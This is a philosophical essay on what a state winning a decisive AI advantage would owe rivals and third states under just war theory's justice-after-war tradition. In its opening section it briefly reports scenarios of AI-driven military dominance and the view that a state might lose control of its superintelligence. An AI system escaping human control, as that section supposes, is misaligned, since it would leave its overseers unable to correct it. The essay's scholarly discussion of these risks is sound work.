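# What Justice After War Requires of a State That Gains a Decisive AI Advantage

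## What it would mean to win, and what justice after war is

Just war theory is the branch of ethics that deals with when a state may go to war, how it may fight, and what the winners and losers owe each other afterwards. This last subject is called *jus post bellum*, or justice after war, and it usually covers occupations, reparations and the trial of defeated leaders. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect another kind of victory, in which one state's lead in AI becomes so large that no rival can resist it. Just war theorists seem to have written little about whether such a state would have to share its lead or give it up, but they have argued for centuries about what victory entitles a state to do, and much of that argument applies here.

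### A decisive strategic advantage

Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state has one when its technology and other means put it far enough ahead to achieve complete world domination, whether or not it ever uses its lead. Bostrom uses a separate word, singleton, for a world order in which one decision-making agency sits at the top and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A state could therefore hold the advantage without making itself a singleton, and most of the moral questions about a winner concern whether, and how far, it may go toward becoming one.

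*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out why some people expect AI to give someone a lead that large, among them Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In their view, the abilities of human experts limit the pace of AI research for as long as humans do it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the pace depends on how good the best systems are, and those systems can also ease shortages by designing faster chips and speeding up production. The leader then has the better AI researchers, so its AI improves faster than anyone else's and the gap keeps growing. Aschenbrenner thinks a head start of a few months could be enough, because in that time one side might move from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones. They expect this process to end in superintelligence,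 AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work.

The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate, large coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that multiplies production. With enough of these, the leader could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. It could then close down every other AI programme by threat or force, leaving nobody able to catch up.

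People who reason this way assume that the leading state can control its own superintelligence. Another group in the same survey agrees about the speed of progress but denies that the state could keep control, and if that group is right there will be no victor to owe anybody anything. A third group expects AI to do much of the work that people now do without letting one state overpower the rest. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate an attempt to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, even if a superintelligence had planned the attempt. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both objections and think them inconclusive, since people may be no better placed to predict what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are to predict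 how humans might defeat them. That comparison is as much a reason to distrust the confident account of how a state would gain the advantage. What a winner would owe is still worth working out as long as there is some real chance that a state will win.

### The race at the end of 2026

No state has a decisive AI advantage now. Rendall and colleagues, whose paper covers events up to mid-September 2026, still call superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility". Yet American politicians talk about AI as a race that can be won. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the race*. Trump has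 declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he insists that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else.

Scholars disagree about whether there is a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that people tied to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that China is bent on reaching superintelligence first and ruling by it. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public behavior does not clearly show it trying to get there first. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. They warn that talk of a race could start one.

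It is also disputed whether any state could win. At most one could, and Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes it more likely that none does, because states in a hurry spend less on keeping their systems under control. If one state did win, it is not obvious who inside the country would benefit. A monopoly on superintelligence might give a domestic dictator the means to take power, and Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the victorious state could keep its own internal order. A theory of what victorious states owe has to assume that the state survives its victory and has a government that can answer for its decisions.

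### Four ways of winning

A state could gain the same advantage in different ways, and what it may justly do afterwards might depend on how it gained the advantage. Here A is the winner, B is its rival, and C is any third state that was never A's opponent.

- A defeats B in a war that B began. Perhaps B attacked because it feared being overtaken; states that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. A's AI then decides the war.
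- B submits to A's threats. Nobody fires a shot, and B signs what A puts in front of it. Aschenbrenner has proposed something close to this. He would have the United States wait until it is clear that it will win and then offer China a deal, in which China accepts limits on the spread of the technology and gets non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return. He expects China to accept because it will have no other option.
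- A disables B's AI projects or weapons without open war, by cyberattack, sabotage or a single strike on its data centres. Afterwards both governments are still in place and neither has declared anything.
- A outgrows everyone without force. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. If most of that progress happened in one country, the rest of the world could find itself helpless before a state that had attacked and threatened no one.

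B's record differs across the cases. If B began the war, it did a wrong for which A might demand something, whereas if A simply outgrew it, B has only fallen behind. C's position is the same throughout, because it has done nothing to A, has signed nothing, and can resist A no better than B can. Real events could mix the cases, for example if A outgrew B for some years and then disabled the few data centres that might have let B recover.

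### The three parts of just war theory

Just war theorists sort their questions into three parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may go to war, *jus in bello* covers how it may fight, and *jus post bellum* covers what victors and vanquished owe each other once the fighting ends. The first two have been the core of the subject for most of its history, while the third is a recent addition. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has argued in *Jus ex Bello* that the theory is incomplete even with all three.

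The parts of just war theory overlap. In *Jus Post Bellum* (2004), the political scientist Gary Bass points out that a government that justifies a war by its aims takes on an obligation to try to achieve them once the war is over. If it removes a genocidal regime and then leaves the country full of weapons and grievances with no security forces, it may forfeit the justice it could have claimed for the war. The limits on fighting also carry over. Bass thinks a state that must use no more violence than its just ends require should also be modest about the ends themselves, which makes total conquest suspect.

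The American political theorist Michael Walzer holds in *The Aftermath of War* that a war and its aftermath must be judged separately, because an unjust war can lead to a just outcome and a just war to an unjust one. Bass is a little stricter. He thinks just conduct afterwards cannot redeem a war that was wrong from the start, though people do think worse of an aggressor that annexes what it conquered than of one that leaves. On either view, one can ask what A owes B and C after its victory without first settling whether A was right to race for it.

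### From Vitoria's judge to the occupation of Iraq

The oldest idea that modern writers on justice after war use comes from Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at the University of Salamanca who lectured on the law of war around 1539. The English text, *The Second Relectio*, ends with three rules of warfare. Under the last rule, the victor should think of himself after the war as sitting between the wronged state and the state that wronged it, and give his verdict "as judge and not as accuser". Vitoria compared the victor to a judge because sixteenth-century Europe had no court above its princes. He believed that all peoples belonged to one community with a common law, which a prince with a just cause had to enforce because the community had no officers of its own.

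However, this judge belongs to one of the two states he is judging. *Francisco De Vitoria's Jus Post Bellum and the Principle of Punitive Justice*, a largely sympathetic reading of the lecture, concedes that the victor rules on both the wrong that started the war and his own conduct during it, and that the scholars who advise him come from his side too. The lecture gives some reason for unease, because Vitoria also lets the victor execute guilty enemies after the danger has passed and enslave the women and children of the Saracens. A's position would be worse than that of Vitoria's prince in one respect. Neighbours might still combine against a prince who judged unfairly, but A's advantage, by definition, means that no neighbours could successfully combine against it.

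Later jurists also compared war to a court case. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius described just war as a kind of litigation that states resort to where no tribunal has jurisdiction. Immanuel Kant dismissed these jurists as "sorry comforters", yet the international relations scholar Alex Bellamy, in *The responsibilities of victory* (2008), groups him with them as holding that a state may fight only until it has vindicated its rights. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also briefly discussed the period after a war, separately from the right to go to war and the right during war, and limited what a victor may do to the freedom of a conquered people.

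Despite that start, theorists mostly neglected the subject until the end of the twentieth century. Walzer gives the best explanation, which is that classic theorists thought *jus ad bellum* already covered the aftermath of war. To go to war justly, a ruler needed a reasonable chance of success, so he had to know what success would look like. He also needed a right intention, so the success he had in mind had to be morally defensible. The just outcome seemed obvious as well. An aggressor had broken an existing order, and the victor had to restore it, with reparations for the damage. If justice after the war is the same as justice before it, there is little left for a separate theory to work out.

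Nazi Germany did not fit that picture, because nobody on the Allied side thought the war could end justly with Hitler in office and the borders of 1939 restored. Interventions to stop mass murder do not fit it either, since an army that halts a massacre and then hands the country back to the killers has achieved very little. Even so, theorists were slow to respond. Bass found nothing about postwar outcomes in two prominent American works of the 1980s, the Catholic bishops' 1983 letter on war and peace and a 1989 book by the philosopher Robert Holmes.

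The modern revival of interest in justice after war began before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1994 the theologian Michael Schuck published a short essay, *When the Shooting Stops*, on what he considered the missing elements of just war theory. The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend came to the subject through Kant. In his article *Kant's Just War Theory*, he observed that few people had thoroughly evaluated Kant's claims about international justice. His book *War and International Justice* (2000) was the most comprehensive treatment of the aftermath of war that Bass could find in 2004. In spring 2002, Orend's *Justice after War* tested principles for ending wars on the Gulf War, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

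The Iraq war made justice after war an urgent subject for people who had not read the theory. Weeks before the invasion, George W. Bush recalled that the United States had left constitutions and parliaments behind in Germany and Japan. Jimmy Carter, who opposed the war, replied in effect that a just war must produce a peace clearly better than what it replaces. Both men tied the justice of the war to its aftermath, and as Bass noted, theorists had not worked out which arguments of that kind were sound. Then the occupation went badly. Walzer, who denies that the justice of an occupation depends on the justice of the invasion, calls the American army "radically unready" for its duties after the fall of the regime and counts that as a violation in its own right. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch argued that the failure to provide for reconstruction weakened any claim that the war had been a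 humanitarian intervention. Scholars kept publishing on the subject for years. *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War* cites Orend's papers of 2000 and 2002, Bass, and work by C.A.J. Coady, Mark Evans and Larry May published between 2008 and 2012.

By 2008 most writers on the subject accepted *jus post bellum* as a third part of just war theory. Bellamy thought this premature. He argued that its supporters had not agreed on where its principles come from, how they relate to the other two parts, or whether a victor's responsibilities follow from every type of war. The last question matters most for A. Vitoria, Bass and Walzer all wrote about victors with armies in the field, so applying their principles to an AI winner is an inference they did not draw themselves. That inference is fairly secure if A has beaten B in a war that B began, but very uncertain if A has merely outgrown everybody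 else.

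## The view that a settlement may only restore the rights that were violated

When B has started a war and lost it, the obvious limit on what A may demand is the wrong that B did. Brian Orend builds his account of justice after war on this idea. His *War* (2000, revised 2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines aggression as the use of armed force in violation of someone else's basic rights. States have rights to their territory and to govern themselves, and individuals have rights to life, liberty and enough to live on. The states' rights depend on the individuals' rights, because a state needs its rights only to protect its people. An aggressor forfeits its own rights, and its victim may then fight to secure the ones that the aggressor violated. The victim may not fight for land, power or revenge, and these motives can hardly justify the terms of a settlement either.

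### Rights as a ceiling

The violated rights therefore limit what the settlement may impose. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, similarly held that a sovereign with a just cause could fight on only until he had managed "to obtain justice and to put himself in a state of security". Bellamy, who quotes him, adds that victors who enforce more than this may give the defeated side grounds for a just war against them.

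Orend agrees, with a caveat. A serious breach of the rules calls at least for new negotiations, perhaps with binding arbitration. At most, it gives the wronged side a just cause for fighting again, and that side must still meet all the other conditions for going to war. One of them is a probability of success, which B would not have, so B could have a just cause against A for decades without ever having the right to go to war over it. Arbitration would not help much either, because A would have to agree to it.

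On this view, a settlement may leave the victim of aggression more secure than it was before the war. Orend, as quoted by Bellamy, says a just war aims at "a more secure possession of our rights", since the old arrangement led to the fighting. This is the part of the theory that is easiest to stretch. Almost any restriction on B's AI would make A slightly safer, so A could present almost any restriction as part of vindicating its rights. But a state that no rival can resist needs very little from a defeated enemy to be secure, so this justification weakens as A's lead grows. A could still point to the risk that B catches up and attacks again, or that B attacks a third state, and those are reasons for some limits on B.

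Orend's list of conditions has changed. Bass reports that the 2000 book had five principles: ending the war once the victor has largely met its objectives, right intention (which rules out revenge), working with a legitimate domestic authority that respects human rights, discrimination (which rules out collective punishment), and proportionality. The encyclopedia entry has seven conditions and covers in more detail what the victor may demand. In *At War's End* (2013), Orend distinguishes a retribution model of settlement from a rehabilitation model and prefers the second, which drops compensation and sanctions and favours changing the defeated regime. The seven conditions best fit the idea of a ceiling on the victor's demands, because by 2013 he was more interested in rebuilding the aggressor than in limiting what the winner could take from it.

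### What A could demand from B

Suppose B attacked A with drone swarms and cyberattacks run by B's military AI programme, and seized a port, some chip factories and copies of A's AI models before A won the war with its own AI.

Orend's condition of proportionality and publicity requires A to keep its terms measured and to announce them. In *At War's End* he explains that a public treaty lets everyone know that the war is over and what to expect next. He notes that rulers in medieval Europe sometimes kept the most important parts of a treaty secret. A hidden clause giving A a way into B's government networks would violate the condition simply because it was secret. The condition also generally rules out insisting on unconditional surrender, which A would be tempted to do because B could gain nothing by refusing.

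Some of Orend's reasons for moderation are prudential. A vengeful settlement makes "a volatile bed one may be forced to sleep in later", and a victor that impoverishes its neighbour makes future conflict more likely. He also tells winners that clear rules serve their selfish interests, because a winner that has done its duty can point to the rules and go home. He thinks the United States would have liked to do that in Afghanistan and Iraq. These reasons would have little influence on A, because B cannot fight it again and nobody can penalize it for staying. The case for moderation then has to rest on Orend's other argument, that victory gives a state power but not the authority to use that power as it likes. A would have to follow the rules because they are right, which is a much less reliable motive than self-interest.

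The settlement's main aim is to vindicate rights, which most plainly requires B to give back the port and the factories. B could return the AI models and still keep a copy, so A could demand that B delete every copy and let inspectors check. Orend also accepts disarmament, because nobody can trust an aggressor, at least in the short term, not to attack again. The National Interest's *To End the War, Ukraine Needs Justice, Not Peace* calls for the aggressor to disarm at least to the point where it cannot renew hostilities. Verified limits on the programme that ran the attack would meet this standard.

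On this view, A may not permanently ban civilian AI in B. B's use of AI to read hospital scans was not part of its attack, so shutting down those systems would not secure any right that B violated. Orend's case for disarming an aggressor also rests on a distrust that ought to fade, so it does not support a permanent ban. A's best reply is that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, since a data centre that designs medicines this month could plan drone attacks next month. If that is true, limits on the military programme alone might not secure much. But it would justify inspecting B's large data centres, or capping for some years what B may train in them, before it would justify a ban. A should also be unusually good at inspection, because its AI is so much better than B's. A could defend a ban only by showing that nothing less would work, and it would have to lift the ban once that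 stopped being true.

The condition of discrimination requires A to distinguish between B's leaders, soldiers and civilians, and gives the civilians reasonable immunity from punitive measures. Orend takes this to rule out sweeping economic sanctions. His main example is the settlement after the 1991 Gulf War, which combined weapons inspections with economic sanctions. UN inspectors worked in Iraq until 1998 and destroyed tons of illegal weapons, including chemical and biological agents. The sanctions devastated civilians but did Saddam Hussein little harm. They may even have strengthened him, because people who had grown poor depended on his government's favours to survive. A general embargo on computer chips or access to AI services would probably have the same effect in B, because the government would decide who got whatever was left. The condition protects civilians from losing what they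 had, but doesn't give them a claim to the new things that A's AI produces.

### Trials

Two of the seven conditions concern punishment. If B was a blatant aggressor, its leaders should face fair and public international trials. Orend says that soldiers on all sides who committed war crimes should also face investigation and possibly trial.

Trials of B's leaders are easy to justify on this view, at least in principle. Bass values trials because they hold individuals to account for what they chose to do and stop them from hiding behind the state. Trials can also remove dangerous people from politics, make atrocities harder to deny and forestall private revenge, though he finds little evidence that they deter later criminals. The difficulty in A's case is finding a court that is independent of A. Orend praises the permanent tribunal at The Hague, the International Criminal Court, because its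 judges come from countries that took no part in the war. But any such country would be a third state, no safer from A than B is. Judges from C would still be better than judges from A, but B's leaders could reasonably wonder whether the court would dare to acquit them.

The rule that soldiers on all sides should be tried for war crimes is even harder to apply. If one of A's cyber units shut down B's water supply without any military reason, its officers should stand trial just as B's officers would for a similar crime. No outside power could make A hand them over, so A would have to prosecute them itself or send them to the international court.

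Orend says that a just peace should satisfy all his conditions, so they set a minimum as well as a maximum. Other writers allow the victor to settle for less. Bellamy describes, but finds problems with, a minimalist view that justice after war only restrains victors. On that view a victor may seek justice and security but may also simply restore the situation before the war. *Reparations, Restitution, and Transitional Justice* argues that a lasting peace after war or atrocity can require compromises even on rights. On trials, Bass concludes that the duty of peace must outweigh the duty of justice, because leaders who expect to be prosecuted may fight to the end. He thinks the Allies were right to accept the surrender of the Central Powers in 1918, even though the trials that followed at Leipzig and Constantinople failed.

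Bass's argument for amnesty assumes that a cornered enemy can still kill a great many people, but A might be able to disarm B whatever B's leaders decide. If so, A would have less excuse for an amnesty than almost any earlier victor. But Bass's argument would apply in full if B still had a few working nuclear weapons.

Orend's last condition is rehabilitation, the reform of the aggressor's institutions in proportion to how depraved the regime is. This may involve only disarmament and retraining the police, but he also allows deep changes to the society's structure, and he calls this the most controversial part of justice after war. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a ceiling, because the victor is now improving B rather than undoing what B did. Walzer explains that theorists are drawn to it anyway because restoration and reparation may be right for the victims and still leave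 the aggressor's regime in power.

### Compensation

According to the encyclopedia entry, A may demand money, subject to proportionality and discrimination. The demand must leave B enough to begin its own reconstruction, and a poll tax on B's civilians is generally impermissible.

An invented example shows what proportionality allows. B did $200 billion of damage and has a GDP of $4 trillion. Paying over 20 years would cost B $10 billion a year, or 0.25% of its GDP. Interest at 3% would raise that to about 0.34%. B would notice the cost but could still rebuild.

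Suppose instead that A demands half of B's output from AI, and that AI accounts for a tenth of B's economy. Half of that is $200 billion a year, or 5% of GDP. B would pay for all the damage in the first year, and after 20 years it would have paid $4 trillion, or twenty times the damage, even if its AI sector never grew. Someone who thinks that an aggressor should end up worse off than before the war, as a thief has to pay a fine as well as return the ring, could defend a sum somewhat above $200 billion. But A is demanding a share of B's future output, which has no connection to the damage, and the payments would rise as B's AI sector grew.

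Who in B should pay is a separate question from how much. If B has 200 million people, a poll tax that raised $10 billion a year would cost each of them $50. A tax that small wouldn't be ruinous, so Orend's objection is that it falls equally on the minister who planned the attack and on someone who marched against it. Walzer doesn't object to citizens sharing the bill, and an anonymous reviewer of *Justice after War* defended him by comparing citizens to shareholders, who lose money when managers break the law. Orend doubts the comparison, since shareholders chose to risk their money in the hope of gain, while citizenship is less voluntary and far weightier. Bass would start with the bank accounts of the leaders who ordered the war. He concedes that these would never be enough, so a broader tax would have to follow, weighted as far as possible toward people who supported the war or profited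 from it. In B, these might be the firms that built the drones and their investors.

This is sensible, but it does not fully solve the problem with Orend's position, because any large payment from B's treasury comes partly out of taxes or public services, so innocent people pay some of it whether or not there is a poll tax. By 2013 Orend had reached that conclusion himself. *At War's End* rejects compensation for the same reason it rejects sanctions, and he would rather the victor invest in the defeated state, as the United States did in Germany and Japan after 1945.

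His main warning is the Treaty of Versailles. John Maynard Keynes charged in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* that the reparations demanded of Germany were ruinous and vindictive, and the collapse of the Weimar Republic seemed to prove him right. In Orend's similar account, the payments, which would have lasted into the 1980s, bankrupted Germany within a few years, and the misery that followed helped bring Hitler to power. Bass reports that historians have been moving away from this account. In the view he describes, reparations were one of several grievances that Hitler exploited, not a fatal blow to Weimar, and the Allies and Americans eased their demands through the Dawes and Young plans. Orend and Bass both cite Margaret MacMillan's history of the 1919 peace conference, though their accounts differ.

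If Bass is right, Versailles is weaker evidence against reparations in general than most people suppose. That would not help A much, because whether a levy on B's whole population is fair does not depend on whether reparations brought down the Weimar Republic. Bass's own arguments for reparations also have less force in A's case. He thinks that someone must pay for the repairs and it had better be the perpetrators, and that reparations show would-be aggressors that war is unprofitable. But A could probably afford its own repairs out of what its AI earns, and nobody would be planning to attack it. Third states that B's attack had also damaged, and that have no such wealth, would have the best claim on B's money.

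A might also owe money. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that even a just war infringes the rights of many civilians, and that they have a claim to compensation even if the harm was proportionate. If the aggressor cannot or will not pay, the duty falls on those who authorised or committed the infringements and benefited from them. If A's counterattack cut the power to B's hospitals, the patients' families would have a claim against A, and A could not plausibly say it was unable to pay.

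### If B violated no right

Orend tells the victor to secure the rights whose violation triggered the war. If A has simply outgrown every other state, there was no such violation, and A may demand nothing, because only a wrong by B could entitle A to make demands of it. A has no more claim to B's territory, money or data centres than it had before it pulled ahead, and it may not close B's AI programme just because it can. One could instead read the theory as silent on this case, since Orend defines war as actual, intentional and widespread armed conflict and says that the mere threat of war does not count, but the argument for limiting the victor's demands gives a clearer answer.

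A would probably reply that B's programme is a threat. The tradition allows some force against threats, though Orend describes it as severely split on when such force is justified. Vattel accepted force against a threatened injury as well as one already received. Hugo Grotius required an immediate and imminent danger, and did not think a general fear of some future threat was enough. Vitoria thought it absurd to punish people for an offence they had not yet committed. Even Vattel's looser wording requires a threatened injury, and B would not injure A merely by catching up with it.

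When B signs under threat, any terms that demand more than B already owed exceed the ceiling. Orend's definition of aggression requires armed force, so he might not call A an aggressor, but Bellamy notes that the United Nations Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force.

If A disabled B's data centres with a missile strike, A is the aggressor and B's rights are the ones to vindicate, so the seven conditions require A to rebuild what it destroyed and put its own leaders on trial. Sabotage by code alone is harder to classify, since Orend illustrates armed force with armies, navies, air forces and missiles. A cyberattack that made generators explode probably counts as armed force. One that quietly corrupted B's training runs for a year might not, though it could do more to decide which state gains the advantage.

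So when nobody has violated any right, the cap still limits what a winner may take, but nothing else. A could meet all seven conditions after a war, or never fight one, and still have a power over B and C that neither could resist. Orend's theory protects states from armed force, and A might not need to use any. C has the least to gain from the theory. A may take nothing from C, because C has wronged nobody, but C has no violated right for a settlement to restore.

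## The view that the winner must restore independence and withdraw

A could keep its demands on B within Orend's limits and still refuse to leave. For example, its officials could run B's ministries for thirty years while taking no more money than B owed. Walzer, Bass and the American philosopher John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), object to this because they think winning a war does not give a state the right to rule the loser. On their view, A must restore B's independence and withdraw quickly. They allow exceptions, above all for genocidal states, but a victor that wants to stay must justify staying.

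### What a just war may aim at

Walzer (1977) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he calls just wars "conservative in character". He means that a state may fight to resist an attack, recover what the aggressor took and get reasonable protection against another attack, and then it has to stop. He thinks the comparison with police work is misleading, because police can arrest a burglar without taking away anyone else's freedom. A state that wants to arrest another state's leaders usually has to conquer the country first, which kills people who had no part in the crime and puts everyone else under foreign rule.

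Walzer rules this out because he holds that even enemy nations have a right to continue existing and, except in extreme circumstances, to run their own politics. Montesquieu and Rousseau had argued that a conqueror could destroy the enemy's state as long as he spared its people. Walzer finds that too permissive. Individuals have a right to political association, so a conqueror who abolishes their state takes something from them. Because the right belongs to B's people, they keep it despite their government's crimes.

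Walzer's main example is the Korean War. When the United States sent troops in 1950, senators said that the only purpose was to drive the North Koreans back to the partition line at the 38th parallel. After General MacArthur's victory at Inchon, the army crossed the parallel, and the goal became a united Korea under a new government. The American ambassador told the United Nations that the parallel was an imaginary line. Walzer asks how, if the line was imaginary, anyone had recognised the original invasion. He blames the change of goal on military hubris more than idealism, and he cites the Israeli philosopher Yehuda Melzer, who noticed that states at war tend to expand their aims to fit their means. A would have greater means than any past victor, and if its AI could redesign B's courts and schools in a month, someone in its government would propose doing it.

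One of Walzer's arguments does not apply to A. He says that an enemy state, unlike a criminal, cannot be stopped from ever acting again except by extermination, exile or dismemberment, so a victor has to treat it as a future partner. A might be able to stop B without any of those, by keeping B's data centres and weapons permanently disabled while life in B's cities continued as before. A would then have no practical need of B as a partner, and B's right to national existence would be the only remaining reason for restraint.

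Rawls says his account of just war follows Walzer's in every significant respect. He holds that a just war aims at a just and lasting peace, especially with the present enemy. Leaders should therefore make clear during the fighting that the enemy society will have its own autonomous regime once peace is secure. The victors may limit its foreign policy for a time, but may not hold its people as serfs or withhold their full liberties indefinitely. Rawls blames wars on leaders and the elites around them, who often keep civilians in ignorance, so on his view most of those people did nothing to forfeit these protections.

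Rawls adds the condition that the new regime should be "well-ordered", though it need not be a liberal democracy. He imagines a Muslim country called Kazanistan that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions, consults every group and does not seek empire. He thinks liberal states should accept it as a member in good standing. B could therefore satisfy the condition with institutions that most people in A would dislike. Bass complains that Rawls never says how long the limits on foreign policy may last, or who has to help the defeated society establish such a regime.

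Walzer and Bass both cite the 1991 Gulf War as a war that stopped in the right place. The American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad. Bass's reason is that the coalition had already undone the aggression and made the Gulf states fairly safe from another attack. Walzer describes the outcome as restoration for both sides and reparations for one. But he admits that President George H. W. Bush called on Iraqis to rebel and then did nothing when the regime crushed those who did. Walzer thinks regime change would have been easier to justify in 1991 than in 2003.

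A critic could reply that the United States invaded Iraq anyway in 2003, so it might as well have overthrown Saddam Hussein in 1991. Walzer answers in a later preface that inspections, sanctions and no-fly zones had kept Iraq from building weapons of mass destruction or massacring its own people, and so made the second war unnecessary. This is a good answer on whether the second war was needed, but it shows that stopping early meant twelve years of coercion.

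A would find it harder to stop than Bush did, because A might be able to take B's capital in an afternoon without losing anyone, while Bush could expect to lose American lives and money by marching on Baghdad. On Walzer's view, this ease doesn't make it permissible for A to go further, because the rights of the enemy's people rule that out, however much the victor would gain.

### Bass's case for restraint

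Bass turns these ideas into a presumption against political reconstruction, meaning that victors should not change a defeated state's government or institutions without a special reason. His three arguments for it differ considerably in strength when the victor is A.

One limit on victors is that they may not remake a country for their own gain. When the United States awarded contracts for rebuilding Iraq, President George W. Bush wanted to exclude France, Germany and Russia, on the ground that they had not risked their soldiers' lives. Bass calls this profoundly wrong, because it would turn a supposedly just war into a way for American companies to make money. He prefers the example of the French-led expedition to Ottoman Syria in 1860, after massacres of Christians there. Other governments suspected France's motives, so Napoleon III had to declare that the expedition would seek no territory,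 no exclusive influence and no trade concessions that other nations could not also have. When France wanted to stay past its deadline of February 1861, it had to convene an international conference, which gave it three more months.

The rule against profiting from reconstruction applies to A unchanged, and A could copy Napoleon III's declaration almost word for word. But France kept its promise while suspicious rivals watched, and A would have no rivals whose suspicion mattered. The Syrian case shows that a powerful state can intervene and then withdraw, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would withdraw when nobody could force it to.

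Bass also argues from proportionality, which he applies to the ends of a war as well as its means. A state cannot remake a country it has not taken over, so a war for political transformation is likely to become a total war, with terrible loss of life. But if A could seize B's government with almost no deaths, this argument's main objection would disappear, and A's lawyers might even claim that a quick, bloodless takeover was the proportionate choice. Proportionality could then restrain A only if the loss of self-government counted as a harm in its own right, so the argument would depend on the right to self-government that Walzer starts from.

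Bass's remaining argument is that victory does not show whose culture or political system is better. After defeating Napoleon, the allied monarchs put a Bourbon king back on the French throne. Bass thinks they were entitled to make sure that France would not attack its neighbours again, but that its political institutions were the business of the French. He rejects John Stuart Mill's claim that foreign conquest could benefit "barbarous" nations. A's victory would show that it had better chips, more chips or an earlier start, and none of these bears on how B should run its schools.

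A might claim, as Mill could not, that its AI knows better than B's politicians what would be good for B. Even if that were true, Bass's concern with consent would still apply. He quotes Churchill's remark that Germans regarded the Weimar Republic as imposed by the enemy, so that it could never hold their loyalty. Good institutions may fail if people think somebody else chose them. A could use the same AI to try to win consent, but consent won by a superhuman persuader would not show much.

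Bass uses prisoners of war to illustrate the respect owed to a defeated state. Captured soldiers are dangerous during the fighting, but once it ends, and assuming nobody expects it to resume soon, they are simply citizens of another country and the victor has to release them. On this reasoning, A may not detain B's best AI researchers for what they know, though they are the prisoners it would most want to keep, since they could rebuild B's programme. Bass notes that the rule is uncontroversial partly because each state wants its own soldiers treated well in return. A would have little reason to worry about that. A could offer to let the researchers stay. In the Korean armistice talks, the American negotiators insisted that prisoners should be free to refuse repatriation, and Walzer thinks they were probably right.

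Bass's argument about security helps B most. He argues that a state fighting in self-defence does not have to change its enemy's politics to be safe, because winning has already worn down the enemy's capabilities. The enemy's intentions then matter much less. He notes that Bismarck did not insist on limiting the French army or navy after 1871. Bass would accept some disarmament, arms control or even border adjustments, but no sweeping internal changes.

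A's lead strengthens this argument in one way, since A has little to fear from a hostile B that is far behind. But the argument is weaker in another way. Destroying a tank factory sets an army back for years, whereas B's engineers would still know how to train models after A had destroyed their data centres, and a single hidden copy of a good model could save them a lot of work. B might also be able to do serious harm without catching up, for instance with an engineered virus. These risks give A a reason to monitor certain laboratories and large computing sites, but not to choose B's president.

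### What A might try to keep

To withdraw, A would have to bring its soldiers home and remove whatever access it had planted in B's power grid, banks and ministries. It would also owe something to anyone in B who had helped it, such as a technician who led inspectors to hidden servers. Walzer says that a departing occupier must make sure such people are safe, or take them in, as France should have done with the Algerians who had fought in its army. He thinks this duty holds even if the war was unjust. The harder cases are arrangements that would let A go on controlling B from a distance.

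A puppet government is the easiest outcome to rule out. One of Bass's examples is Ariel Sharon's plan, as Israeli defence minister in 1982, to install a Maronite-led government in Lebanon that would shut out the Palestine Liberation Organization and make peace with Israel. Walzer thinks a new regime must be strong enough to survive when the foreign army leaves. But A could pass that test by withdrawing every soldier and leaving B's president in office with policing and propaganda systems that only A could operate. A better test would be whether B's government could survive if A switched those systems off.

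Surveillance is a harder case, because it can be a reasonable form of prevention. Walzer defends the forceful containment of a brutal regime that has attacked its neighbours or massacred its people and might do so again. This would cover inspections of the programme that attacked A. But A could also read every message that B's ministers sent and call that prevention. Marx saw the same danger in Germany's demand for Alsace-Lorraine in 1870. If military interests set the limits, he wrote, "there will be no end to claims", because any frontier could be improved by annexing a bit more land. Similarly, A could cite any gap in its surveillance as a reason to extend it.

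Walzer asks only for a peace that is safer than before, so A should monitor far less than it could. He also regrets that the United States did nearly all the work of containing Iraq. He suggests that if other states had shared that work, they might have contained American power as well. Inspectors from C could not overrule A, but they could publish what they saw and refuse to certify an inspection that was really espionage.

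Rawls's phrase "for a time" rules out a permanent veto over B's foreign policy, and none of these writers supports a veto over its domestic policy. A would probably ask for something that sounded more modest, such as the right to cancel any of B's laws that affected AI. If AI were doing most of the work in B's economy, this right would extend to laws on taxes, medicine, schools and the army. A ten-year limit on B's military AI, with a date for review, would be far easier to defend.

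On trade, Walzer says that occupiers must not claim economic privileges or contracts that are unavailable to other states. An exclusive thirty-year deal for A's companies to run B's computing would break this rule. But A would hardly need such a deal, because if B opened its market to everyone on equal terms, A's companies would probably win most of the business with better products. That would satisfy the rule, but B's hospitals and banks would still depend on A. These writers would probably have to accept that result, provided B could tax, regulate or expel the companies.

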